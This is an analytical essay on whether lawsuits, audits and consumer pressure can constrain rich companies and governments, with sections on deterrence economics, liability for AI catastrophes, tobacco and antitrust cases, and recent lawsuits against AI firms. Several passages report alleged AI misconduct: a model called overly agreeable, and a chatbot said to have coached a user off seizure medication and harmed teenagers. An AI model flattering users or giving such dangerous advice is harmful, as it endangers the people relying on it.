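# Whether courts, auditors and consumer activism can constrain actors wielding money, force and advanced AI

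## What it takes to constrain a powerful actor

People often name courts, auditors and consumers as checks on governments and large companies. A court can order a party to do something or to stop. An outside auditor checks whether a claim is true or an organisation meets a standard, then gives an opinion. Consumers can take their money elsewhere, or organise a boycott to change a seller's conduct. All three come up in the debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), where a few companies train the most capable general-purpose models and governments are among the customers. None of the three commands an army, and each has far less money than these companies and governments. What makes a rich company or an armed government obey a judge, an auditor or a crowd of customers?

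### Constraint, influence and voluntary restraint

An institution constrains an actor when the actor behaves differently than it otherwise would because the institution can penalize or prevent the alternative.

Political scientists have long judged power by comparing what people do with what they would have done otherwise. In *The Concept of Power*, Dahl imagined a man on a street corner who "commands" every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he has power over traffic, because they were going to drive on the right anyway. A policeman who sends cars left or right at a junction where most of them ordinarily go straight does have such power. Dahl measured power as the probability that someone acts in a certain way when you threaten or ask them, minus the probability that they would act that way without the threat or request. In his example, a student named Jones has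 a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If the professor threatens to fail him, the chance rises to 99 in 100, so the professor's power over Jones's holiday reading is 0.99 minus 0.01, or 0.98. If the threat made no difference to the probability, the professor would have no power over whether Jones read the book.

Dahl used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably, but here it helps to define constraint more narrowly than influence. A scientist who persuades an executive that a product is dangerous has changed his conduct, but she cannot penalize him if he changes his mind next month. Voluntary restraint protects outsiders even less, since whoever made the promise can withdraw it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a Congressional hearing that regulation of AI was "essential". *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, from the AI Now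 Institute, a critic of the industry, reports that within fifteen months he was lobbying against what it calls a "minor" safety provision. Altman may have had honest objections to that provision, and nothing in his testimony obliged him to support it. A promise constrains a company only when someone else can enforce it, for instance because the company has written it into a contract.

### Four steps from breach to sanction

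To penalize a powerful actor for misconduct, people must find out what happened, prove it, decide on a sanction and carry it out.

The political scientist Mark Bovens describes nearly the same sequence from the side of the actor who has to answer. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, he defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum (a parliament, a court, an audit office), the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Without at least the possibility of a sanction, he argues, the actor is only supplying information. The sanction can be informal: a minister may have to resign, or bad publicity may ruin an official's career. Bovens also distinguishes accountability from transparency, because an organisation can publish a great deal without any particular body having to scrutinise it.

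The actor escapes sanction if any one step fails, so moderate weaknesses compound quickly. If each of four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, given that the previous one succeeded, the actor is sanctioned in about 41 per cent of cases (0.8⁴).

Courts, auditors and consumers each cover only part of the sequence:

- A court can weigh the proof and decide on a sanction itself, but it waits for someone to bring a case, and it relies on police, banks and officials to carry out its orders.
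- An auditor can find out and document what happened, provided that a law or a contract opens the books, and then needs a regulator, a court, investors or a parliament to attach a consequence.
- Consumers can decide on a sanction and carry it out by refusing to buy, but they depend on journalists, insiders, auditors and courts for the facts.

According to Bovens, national audit chambers and ombudsmen can expose waste and recommend improvements, but they usually cannot enforce their recommendations. They rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister, who in turn puts pressure on the heads of the agency. Anyone in that chain may decline to act. Newer proposals for AI have the same weakness. A March 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, argued that the public can trust neither states nor companies to protect it, and that independent oversight boards, civil-society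 watchdogs, academic laboratories and "user councils" should act together as a counterweight. A user council could judge a chatbot, but it would need powers granted by a legislature or a court to compel documents or collect a fine.

Courts also decline to decide some disputes. The legal scholars Bradley and Morrison (2013) point out that US courts have generally refused to consider whether a president needs authorisation from Congress before starting hostilities. When members of Congress sued over the use of force in Libya in 2011, a federal court held that they lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case. Cases dismissed this way never reach the stage of proof, however strong they are.

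### How money, force and AI attack the steps

Money helps a defendant mainly in the middle of the sequence. A rich defendant can contest every request for documents, hire the specialists the other side wanted, and appeal each ruling, while the disputed conduct continues and earns revenue. If it loses, it can often pay the fine and carry on. But money seldom enables a company to refuse outright to comply with a final judgment, because the company keeps its assets in banks and buildings that a court's officers can reach. A firm that ignored the judgment would soon find its accounts frozen.

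Force protects a government at the last step, enforcement, because the people who would have to seize its property or arrest its officials work for it. Levinson notes in *Personal Morality and Political Justice* that Anglo-American legal thought has for centuries treated law as something the state makes and imposes on its subjects, a view that doesn't easily fit law that binds the state itself. A government can also interfere at the start, by classifying records or keeping inspectors out. But unlike a company's slow appeals, a government's open refusal to comply is visible to everyone, including the officials, soldiers and voters whose cooperation it needs.

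Advanced AI could weaken the sequence at several points. Its operators can hide their conduct more easily when decisions come from a model whose workings outsiders cannot read, or when the evidence lies in more machine-generated records than any team could review. A system that takes thousands of actions an hour can do its damage, and its owner can replace it with a new version, before a judge schedules a hearing. Where AI replaces employees and officials, it also removes people who might have refused an order or reported it. It is still unclear how much each of these matters, and auditors can use AI too, for example to search a million documents. The advantage probably goes to whoever controls access to the systems and logs, which at the outset is the actor under scrutiny.

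### When a penalty deters

Most actors under constraint never reach the fourth step. They look ahead, estimate what a breach would cost and decide against it. The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of that estimate. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in elsewhere, and he meant this to cover white-collar and traffic violations as much as burglary. If Y is the income from the offence, f the money value of the punishment, p the probability of conviction and U the benefit (utility) that the offender gets from a sum of money, the expected utility is

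p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y).

For an offender who values every dollar equally, this reduces to Y − p × f. Write g for the gain, the amount by which Y exceeds the best lawful alternative. The penalty deters when

p × f > g,

that is, when the probability of the sanction times its size is greater than the gain.

If a company would earn $100 million more by concealing a defect than by disclosing it, and one such company in ten pays a $500 million fine, the expected penalty is $50 million and concealment is profitable. Legislators could make it unprofitable by raising the fine above $1 billion, or investigators could do so by raising the chance of a fine above one in five. But a company that owns $800 million in total cannot pay more than that, so a larger fine would not deter it further, and the chance of a fine must exceed one in eight. Delay weakens the penalty further, because a fine paid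 in ten years costs less than the same fine today.

In this simple form, doubling the odds has the same effect as doubling the fine. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly believe the odds matter more, though he said none of the prominent theories explained why. If that view is right, a regulator short of money would do better to hire investigators than to ask for higher maximum fines.

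The gain, g, depends on how much the institution demands. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) models this for trade treaties that no court enforces, where the only punishment for cheating is that the other side raises its tariffs again. In the model, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if cheating brings two periods of retaliation. Longer retaliation supports deeper cuts, but even permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but the general relation also applies to courts and regulators. The more a rule demands of a powerful actor, the more enforcement it needs.

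Becker's condition fits firms fairly well. A company exists largely to make money, a fine reduces it, and the managers who decide answer to the owners who pay. In a government, deciding and paying are not linked in this way, and the best evidence on this concerns American police. Schwartz's *How Governments Pay* starts from her earlier finding that individual officers virtually never contribute to the settlements and judgments against them. The Week's *Police don't pay damages in civil rights cases* gives her figures for large cities between 2006 and 2011, when officers paid $171,300 of the $735 million awarded in 9,225 cases, or roughly 0.02 per cent. Police departments do not bear the loss either. The Appeal's *Spending Billions on Policing, Then Millions on Police Misconduct* summarises her survey of 100 cities, in which even the departments that nominally paid used money set aside for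 the purpose, and the city provided more when that ran out. The amount of misconduct therefore made no difference to a department's finances. Payouts are also small for the city as a whole. Schwartz told CBS News that they come to less than 1 per cent of the local budget in most jurisdictions.

Some legal scholars reply that damages still put pressure on governments, because elected officials cannot spend that money on what their voters want. That is plausible, but when damages are under 1 per cent of a budget, the pressure must usually be slight. A government responds to money mostly because of its effect on votes and careers, and voters may like the illegal policy. Schauer (2010), a legal philosopher, proposed as a hypothesis for others to test that officials rarely obey the law just because it is the law, and rarely suffer politically for illegal acts whose results their constituents approve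 of. If this is even partly right, fining the treasury is a poor way to constrain a popular government, and the sanction has to take away something the people in charge would personally mind losing.

### What counts as evidence of constraint

Evidence that a court, audit or boycott has constrained a powerful actor must show that the actor behaved differently than it would have otherwise. A ruling or an audit report does not show this by itself, and a headline about a boycott is even weaker evidence.

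A high compliance rate may not show that a rule constrains anyone. Scholars whom Downs and colleagues call the "managerial school" observed that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. They concluded that most breaches come from vague wording or a lack of administrative capacity, which consultation and technical help can fix. Downs and colleagues accepted the observation but disputed the conclusion. They gave the example of a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts. Orchestras in her district, where rehearsals were cut by 75 percent, make no more mistakes than those in a district that kept its funding, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to choose ones they can keep. The same doubt applies to an AI company that passes every audit against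 a standard it helped to write. Its clean record is informative only if we know how far the standard departs from what the company was already doing.

A president who acts lawfully may do so out of political self-interest, and from outside this looks the same as being constrained by law. Bradley and Morrison call this problem "observational equivalence". A violation doesn't prove that the law had no force either, since other considerations may have outweighed it. Bradley and Morrison's test is whether a rule's legal status can ever be the deciding factor. Their example is the 2011 dispute over the debt ceiling, the statutory limit on US federal borrowing. Several commentators urged President Obama to exceed the limit on his own authority, including the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who hold that politics and public opinion restrain presidents and that law does very little.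 Obama declined, and said publicly that his lawyers were "not persuaded that that is a winning argument". The episode is some evidence against Posner and Vermeule's view, though a politician can always cite his lawyers to explain a choice he made for other reasons.

Better evidence comes from timing and comparison. Dahl required that the attempt to exert power come before the response. In his example, a company president seems powerful because each new policy he issues is obeyed at once, until someone discovers that the head of sales had proposed each one to him beforehand. A firm that withdraws a product after a lawsuit may also have planned the withdrawal a year earlier, which its internal documents would show. It also helps to know what similar firms did when nobody sued them, and whether the conduct resumed after the court order expired.

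The size of the change matters too. Bradley and Morrison concede that their test is easy to pass, since law would pass it even if it only tipped decisions that were already close. In Dahl's terms, a court order that raises the chance of good conduct from 50 to 55 per cent still counts as a constraint, but its value is 0.05, compared with the professor's 0.98.

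## How lawsuits restrain large firms, and where they fall short

An injured person who sues a company can force it to hand over internal documents and, if she wins, to pay damages. Few others outside government have that power. But her case must first get through several stages, and a rich defendant can spend money at each one to stop her or wear her out. Most suits against AI companies are in the United States, so American rules matter most here.

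### From complaint to collection

A plaintiff first needs a right to sue. Federal courts require a concrete injury of her own, so someone who merely fears what a company may do next year usually has no case. She may also have signed the right away. Many consumer contracts contain an arbitration clause, which sends disputes to a private arbitrator, and a class-action waiver, which stops customers from combining their claims. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the Supreme Court enforced such terms against a couple who objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. Hardly any lawyer will take a $30 case, so a company that overcharges a million people by $30 each can expect to keep most of the money. OpenAI's terms of use for ChatGPT contain both clauses for American users.

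Arbitration clauses can backfire, because the company normally pays a fee for each case. Amazon dropped its clause in 2021 after lawyers filed about 75,000 individual demands over its Echo speakers. The clauses also bind only people who agreed to them, so they generally don't stop bystanders or state attorneys general from suing.

Next the defendant asks the judge to dismiss the case before it has to hand over any documents. Since two Supreme Court decisions in 2007 and 2009, plaintiffs in federal court have had to allege facts that make their claims plausible, which is hard when the company holds those facts. Software companies have had further protection at this stage. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, explains in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) deals mostly with physical harm, that lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care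 for a programmer, and that users click through contracts in which the developer disclaims all liability. He thinks this protection has begun to weaken and that AI may end it.

If the case is not dismissed, discovery begins, and each side can compel the other to produce documents and answer questions under oath. A large company can hand over more documents than the plaintiff can easily review, withhold records by claiming they contain confidential legal advice, and ask for a protective order that keeps the rest out of public view. It can also settle. Only about one federal civil case in a hundred reaches trial, and many settlements pay the plaintiff on the condition that she keep quiet, so the next victim has to uncover the same facts again.

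Plaintiffs who win at trial may still wait years while the defendant appeals. In 1994, a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. Exxon appealed until 2008, when the Supreme Court cut the sum to about $500 million.

A court can award damages, which a profitable company may simply pay, or issue an injunction, which orders the company to do something or stop doing it. Someone then has to check that the company obeys the injunction.

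Collecting damages from a solvent firm is usually easier than winning the case, though some firms try to make it harder. In 2021 Johnson & Johnson faced claims from tens of thousands of people who blamed its talcum powder for their cancers. It moved the claims into a new subsidiary, which filed for bankruptcy two days later. Courts rejected this plan and two later versions, the last in 2025, but the first alone delayed the lawsuits for more than a year.

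### When the harm exceeds what the firm can pay

Collection fails when the firm does not have the money, which lawyers call being judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows how this affects the firm's behaviour before any accident happens. The expected penalty stops growing once the liability exceeds what the defendant owns, so someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000.

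If a firm worth 100 runs a one-in-ten risk of causing harm of 1,000, the expected harm is 100, but the firm's expected penalty is only 10 because it can lose no more than it is worth. Precautions costing 20 that cut the risk to one in a hundred would reduce the expected harm to others by 90 but the firm's expected penalty by only 9, so the firm does not take them. It may also enter a business it should have stayed out of. Shavell's example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses.

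The size of the problem depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than due care. Shavell found that negligence gives a judgment-proof firm a stronger incentive to take care, because due care frees it from liability. If the precautions in the example cost 9.5, a strictly liable firm that took them would still face an expected penalty of 1, for a total of 10.5, so it would do better to take none and risk 10. Under negligence, the firm would take them, because it would pay 9.5 and owe nothing more.

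The largest AI companies are worth hundreds of billions of dollars and could pay for most accidents, but not the worst ones. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If a company caused a disaster on that scale, its shares would quickly collapse, leaving it even less able to pay.

Insurance could fill part of the gap, but judgment-proof firms, which have too little money to pay full damages, have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, a man with $30,000 who insured himself for the full $100,000 would spend seven-tenths of his premium covering losses he would not otherwise have to pay. Insurance makes firms more careful only if the insurer can observe their precautions and set premiums accordingly. Otherwise, insured firms may take more risks than before.

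### Liability for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that nobody could compensate the victims. He wants courts to charge for that risk before a catastrophe happens, by adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse.

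Suppose that releasing a certain model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, none of which the company would pay in practice, because after such an event there might be no company left to sue. Suppose also that the release carries a 1 in 100 chance of a lesser accident of the same kind, which does $50 million of damage before somebody stops it. For the company to feel the whole $1 billion in advance, the court hearing the lesser case would have to add punitive damages D such that

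1/100 × D = $1 billion, or D = $100 billion.

If lesser accidents were more common, at 1 in 10, $10 billion would be enough. So the method suits dangers that cause many smaller accidents first, and it does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without any.

Few companies could pay $100 billion, so Weil combines the damages with compulsory insurance. A Harvard College (2026) announcement of his talk there lists strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for risks that no insurer can cover. He includes strict liability because, according to his post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, current law requires the victim to prove negligence and narrowly limits punitive damages. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to dynamite and pet tigers, whose owners must pay for injuries even if they took reasonable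 precautions. Shavell's analysis finds strict liability the weaker rule when a firm cannot pay, so Weil's scheme depends heavily on the insurance. Strict liability still has an advantage, because negligence works only if a court can determine what due care would have been, and experts disagree about that for the newest AI systems.

Ball objects to relying on tort liability for AI at all. He argues that COVID-19 vaccines, rocket launches and social media all developed under some legal protection from lawsuits, and that ending software's protection could bring American innovation to "a dramatic halt". He would let AI companies and their customers divide the risks by contract, perhaps with AI systems negotiating the terms, in exchange for a shield against tort claims. One of his readers replied that this misses the main case, which is harm to a bystander who has signed no contract with the developer.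 If the developer was careless, somebody still has to bear the loss, and the developer could have prevented it much more cheaply than the bystander.

Ball concedes that contracts would probably not cover catastrophes. But he doubts that liability would do much to prevent them either, because managers tend to ignore risks that large instead of investing to reduce them. Weil's damages partly answer this objection, since they attach the cost to accidents that managers can imagine. But a jury would have to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that did not happen, and Ball notes that nobody has a good quantitative model of such risks. In my example, lowering the chance of catastrophe from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 would cut the award from $100 billion to $10 billion, and experts' estimates differ by more than tenfold.

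Even with an agreed number, punitive damages this large could be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation will rarely be acceptable, and $100 billion would be 2,000 times the $50 million in compensation. The Court has also let juries consider the harm that a defendant's conduct could have caused, so Weil has an argument, but it would be hard to win.

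Companies might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk. For example, a developer could train its model to avoid the petty frauds that bring lawsuits without fixing whatever might make it catastrophically dangerous. Weil accepts that this is a problem in a reply to a comment on the post. He would make the size of the award depend on how much precautions against the small harm also reduce the large one. That is sound in principle, but the jury would have a second quantity to estimate.

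In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) was responding to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would give tort law a smaller role, mainly filling gaps until legislators set up proper regulation. By contrast, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues warn in *Against AI Half Measures* that companies have turned audits and assessments into box-checking, and that these do not replace liability when AI harms the public. No court has yet awarded damages of the kind Weil proposes. The best evidence of what liability can do to a rich industry that causes enormous harm comes from lawsuits against cigarette makers.

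### Forty years of tobacco suits

American smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954. Over the next forty years they and their families brought about 800 claims. They won at trial twice, and appeals courts overturned both verdicts.

Tobacco companies told juries that smokers had known the risks and chosen to smoke, while telling the public that science had not proved them. They refused to settle and fought every motion. In 1983 Rose Cipollone, who was dying of lung cancer, sued three of the companies. Five years later a jury awarded her widower $400,000, but an appeals court threw the award out. In 1992, after a partial victory in the Supreme Court, the family dropped the case. A lawyer for R.J. Reynolds wrote in a 1988 memo that the company had won such cases by making the other side spend all its money.

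A paralegal named Merrell Williams secretly copied thousands of pages at a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. In spring 1994, about 4,000 of them reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. In one of them, written in 1963, the company's general counsel said that nicotine was addictive and that the company was in the business of selling it. Weeks before Glantz received the pages, the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive.

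The same month Glantz received the papers, Mississippi sued the industry for what it had spent treating poor smokers. The companies could not argue that the state had chosen to smoke, as they could with an individual smoker, and they could not wear it down as they had the Cipollones. More than forty states eventually sued. Liggett, the smallest of the big manufacturers, broke with the others and gave the states its documents, and Minnesota's lawyers obtained more than 30 million pages from the industry through discovery.

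Four states settled separately with the tobacco companies for about $40 billion. In November 1998 the other 46 signed the Master Settlement Agreement, in which the companies promised to pay roughly $206 billion over 25 years. The companies also agreed to stop advertising with cartoon characters and billboards, end most branded merchandise, close the industry's lobbying and research bodies, and publish their internal documents.

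The companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack almost immediately, so smokers bore much of the settlement's cost. That may have been the agreement's most useful effect, because higher prices discourage smoking, especially among young people. The share of high-school students who smoked fell from 36 per cent in 1997 to 22 per cent in 2003. The adult rate barely changed between 1990 and 1998, then fell from 24 per cent to 21 per cent by 2005. The lawsuits did not cause all of this decline, since states were also raising cigarette taxes in those years. The states spent only a few cents of each settlement dollar on tobacco control.

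Litigation changed the conduct of the tobacco industry, a very rich one, 44 years after the first suit. For the first forty of those years, the expected penalty was close to zero, while cigarettes were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year.

### Microsoft and Google

Governments have more money and patience than private plaintiffs like the Cipollones, and in antitrust cases they can ask a court to reorganise a company. The two largest American cases against technology firms began 22 years apart and took about the same time, and neither carried a fine.

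| | Microsoft | Google (search) |
|---|---|---|
| Government sued | May 1998 | October 2020 |
| Judge found a violation | April 2000 | August 2024 |
| Government asked for | A split into two companies, one for Windows and one for other software | Sale of the Chrome browser, an end to payments for default placement, sharing of search data |
| Court ordered | November 2002: disclose technical information to rival developers, stop punishing computer makers that promoted rivals | September 2025: no exclusive contracts, share some search data with qualified rivals |
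| Complaint to remedy | Four and a half years | Almost five years |

The government accused Microsoft of using its Windows monopoly to crush Netscape, whose web browser threatened that monopoly. In June 2000 a trial judge ordered Microsoft to be split up. A year later the appeals court agreed that Microsoft had broken the law, but it overturned the split and removed the judge from the case for giving interviews about it. The new Bush administration then stopped seeking a split. By the time a milder remedy took effect, AOL had bought Netscape, and Microsoft's browser had more than 90% of the market.

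The case may still have restrained Microsoft beyond the terms of the final order. Bill Gates said in 2019 that if the lawsuit hadn't distracted Microsoft, its phone operating system would have become the main one instead of Google's Android. He has an interest in blaming the lawsuit, but if he is even partly right, the years of litigation held the company back more than the remedy did.

Google paid $26.3 billion in 2021 to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the exclusive deals were illegal, but he let Google keep Chrome and go on paying for default placement as long as the contracts were not exclusive. He gave the rise of AI chatbots as one reason for restraint, since they now compete with Google to answer the same questions. Shares in Google's parent company rose about 9 per cent the next day, and both sides appealed in early 2026. ChatGPT was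 released two years after the government filed its complaint, and a court that takes five years to reach a remedy will often be ruling on a market that has already changed.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The first major payment by an AI company came much faster. In 2024 Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, for using pirated copies of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training an AI model on books was fair use, which copyright law permits. But he also ruled that Anthropic had violated the authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a central library, according to The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. The company settled for $1.5 billion before a trial on damages. A judge gave final approval in July 2026 and awarded the lawyers about $101 million in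 fees, down from the $187.5 million they had requested.

Anthropic's settlement comes to about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, as the Associated Press reported in *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). At trial, the company could have owed up to $150,000 for each book it wilfully infringed, according to Hamit (2026), in *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5B copyright settlement*. The maximum for all the books in the settlement would have been about $72 billion, enough to ruin the company. Press reports of "hundreds of billions" must be based on more of the 7 million files. The legal minimum of $750 a book would have come to about $360 million.

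In September 2025, soon after it settled, Anthropic said its revenue was running at more than $5 billion a year, so it had agreed to pay the equivalent of three or four months' sales. Its sales have since grown so fast that the same sum is a much smaller burden. Still, $3,000 a book is perhaps a hundred times the retail price, so any AI company that looks at the case will conclude that it should buy its books.

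The settlement changed Anthropic's conduct only modestly. HotHardware's *Judge Approves Historic $1.5 Billion Anthropic AI Copyright Settlement* reports that Anthropic must destroy the pirated files but can keep its trained models and continue training on books it acquires lawfully. The company had begun buying and scanning printed books on a large scale before Bartz sued. Alsup's ruling records that it had by then become less enthusiastic about the pirated copies for legal reasons, so the threat of liability seems to have influenced its conduct before there was a lawsuit.

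### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk sought much more from OpenAI and got nothing. He had helped found it as a non-profit, and in 2024 he sued the company, Sam Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, for turning it into a business. According to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*, he wanted $150 billion, Altman's removal, and the reversal of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) puts the sum at up to $134 billion.

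In May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The time limit was three years for one of his claims and two for the other. The jurors answered only the questions about timing, so nobody has decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk said he would appeal.

He also had a rival AI company, and OpenAI told the jury that he was trying to sabotage a competitor. People who can afford to sue the richest firms often have their own interests in the case, and their suits may fail for reasons unrelated to the public's complaint.

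OpenAI changed its plans while the case was under way. In May 2025 it announced that the non-profit would keep control of the business, and it attributed the decision to discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The two attorneys general supervise charities in their states and could have blocked the restructuring. Musk's suit may have added to the pressure, but the attorneys general had no trouble establishing their right to act.

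### Chatbots and the deaths of users

Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide have led to several product changes but few disclosed payments. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The judge refused to dismiss the case in May 2025. That autumn, facing more suits and pressure from politicians, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

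The parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025. The company denies responsibility and, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports, attributes the harm at least partly to Raine's "misuse" of ChatGPT. But a week after the suit, OpenAI announced parental controls, and it introduced them within a month. It was already working on safeguards, so the suit may mainly have sped up that work.

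The withdrawal of GPT-4o, the model at the centre of many of the suits, is weaker evidence. OpenAI removed it from its consumer app in February 2026, after critics had called it overly agreeable. But the company had first tried to retire it in early August 2025, weeks before the Raines sued. It brought the model back because users complained, so at that point customers had more influence over the product than any court did.

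The parents of Bowen Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, are also suing over GPT-4o's last days in the app. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, they allege that the model planned her withdrawal from her seizure medicine over 25 days, and that she died the day before OpenAI removed the model. The allegations remain unproven. Their lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models firmly forbid reproducing copyrighted text but treat medical advice more leniently. One possible reason is that publishers are richer and better organised plaintiffs than patients. Copying is also easier to define than bad advice.

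In October 2026 the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, also sued OpenAI over his death. They want damages, and they want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies that it is safe for them, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026).

States are now suing too, as they did with tobacco companies. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October, each in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight have Republican attorneys general, and that 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta. The states accuse OpenAI of misleading users about safety, so they can use consumer protection laws without proving what caused each death.

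Plaintiffs suing large firms have a recent success to copy. In August 2026 Meta ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to its platforms by agreeing to pay the states up to $18 billion. Anadolu's *What will change for teens after Meta's landmark settlement?* puts the guaranteed part at about $12.7 billion over ten years. The rest depends on whether rival platforms adopt similar protections and meet related payment conditions. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to Arab News' *Meta reaches landmark $18 billion settlement with US states*, so the guaranteed payments average about 0.6 per cent of that revenue a year. Four of the states had been expected to seek nearly $200 billion. Florida's attorney general refused to sign and called the payouts "peanuts", and Meta's shares rose on the news of the settlement.

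The conduct terms do more to reduce the teenage attention that Meta sells. Users under 18 get a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram unless a parent allows more, and most of both apps is unavailable to them between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must also accept an independent auditor, who will assess whether it has introduced the features and whether they work (News Anyway, *Meta Teen Social Media Settlement Brings Platform Overhaul and $17bn Penalty*, 2026). But Meta keeps its personalised recommendations and targeted advertising, and it admitted no wrongdoing.

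OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for teenagers two months after Florida sued, in the same month as Meta's settlement. The eight states suing OpenAI say the launch does not prove the product safe, according to Outlook India's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Child Safety Failures*. OpenAI says it already has industry-leading protections for young users and wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

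Besides penalties and damages, the states want orders changing how ChatGPT works. According to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026), they also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. This demand goes well beyond anything in the Meta settlement. A judge who granted it would have to decide what counts as ensuring alignment, which AI researchers have not agreed on.

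## Why governments obey courts that command no force

Unlike a company, a government that loses a lawsuit employs the officials who would have to enforce the judgment. Alexander Hamilton described this problem in *The Federalist 78* (1788), which defended the proposed US Constitution. He wrote that the executive holds the sword and the legislature commands the purse. The judiciary, he wrote, has "neither FORCE nor WILL, but merely judgment", and needs the executive's help even to carry out its own decisions.

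Hamilton called the judiciary the weakest branch to reassure critics of the Constitution who disliked judges serving for life. He argued that judges could never successfully attack the other two branches and needed secure tenure to stand up to them. He also expected legislators to moderate unjust laws before passing them if they foresaw trouble in court. He did not explain why people with soldiers and money would give way to people with neither. Yet governments in established democracies obey most rulings, including many that they detest. Judges cannot force them to, so the explanation must lie in what other people would do if the government refused.

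### A ruler and two groups of citizens

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats respect for citizens' rights as a coordination problem, in which each person's best choice depends on what others will do. A ruler faces two groups, A and B. If he robs one, he succeeds unless both resist, so he robs A and gives B a share to keep B from resisting.

Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, put numbers on the model so that people could play it for money. The ruler takes 6 from A, but half of that goes to waste, and he passes 1 of the remaining 3 to B. Suppose that each group starts with 8 and that resisting costs 1, whether or not it works. Once the ruler has moved against A, the two groups end up with these amounts:

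| | B goes along | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes along** | A 2, B 9 (ruler succeeds) | A 2, B 8 (ruler succeeds) |
| **A resists** | A 1, B 9 (ruler succeeds) | A 7, B 7 (ruler fails) |

If they play once and care only about their own payoffs, the ruler wins. B gets 9 by going along, whatever A does, and at most 8 by resisting. A can work this out, so it accepts 2 rather than lose another 1 by resisting alone.

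But citizens live under a government for years, and B could be the next victim. Suppose both groups resist any robbery, whoever suffers it, as long as the other group has always done the same. If either group ever fails to resist, cooperation ends and the ruler robs both of them from then on. B now has to compare 7 this year and 8 in every later year with 9 this year and 2 in every later year. Resisting costs B 2 now and saves it 6 a year afterwards. If B values each year at a fraction δ of the year before, resisting pays when

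6 × (δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = 6δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 2, which means δ ≥ 1/4.

So B would resist even if it cared only a quarter as much about next year as about this year. The ruler foresees this and leaves A alone, and nobody has to fight. To an outsider, the ruler seems simply to respect the law.

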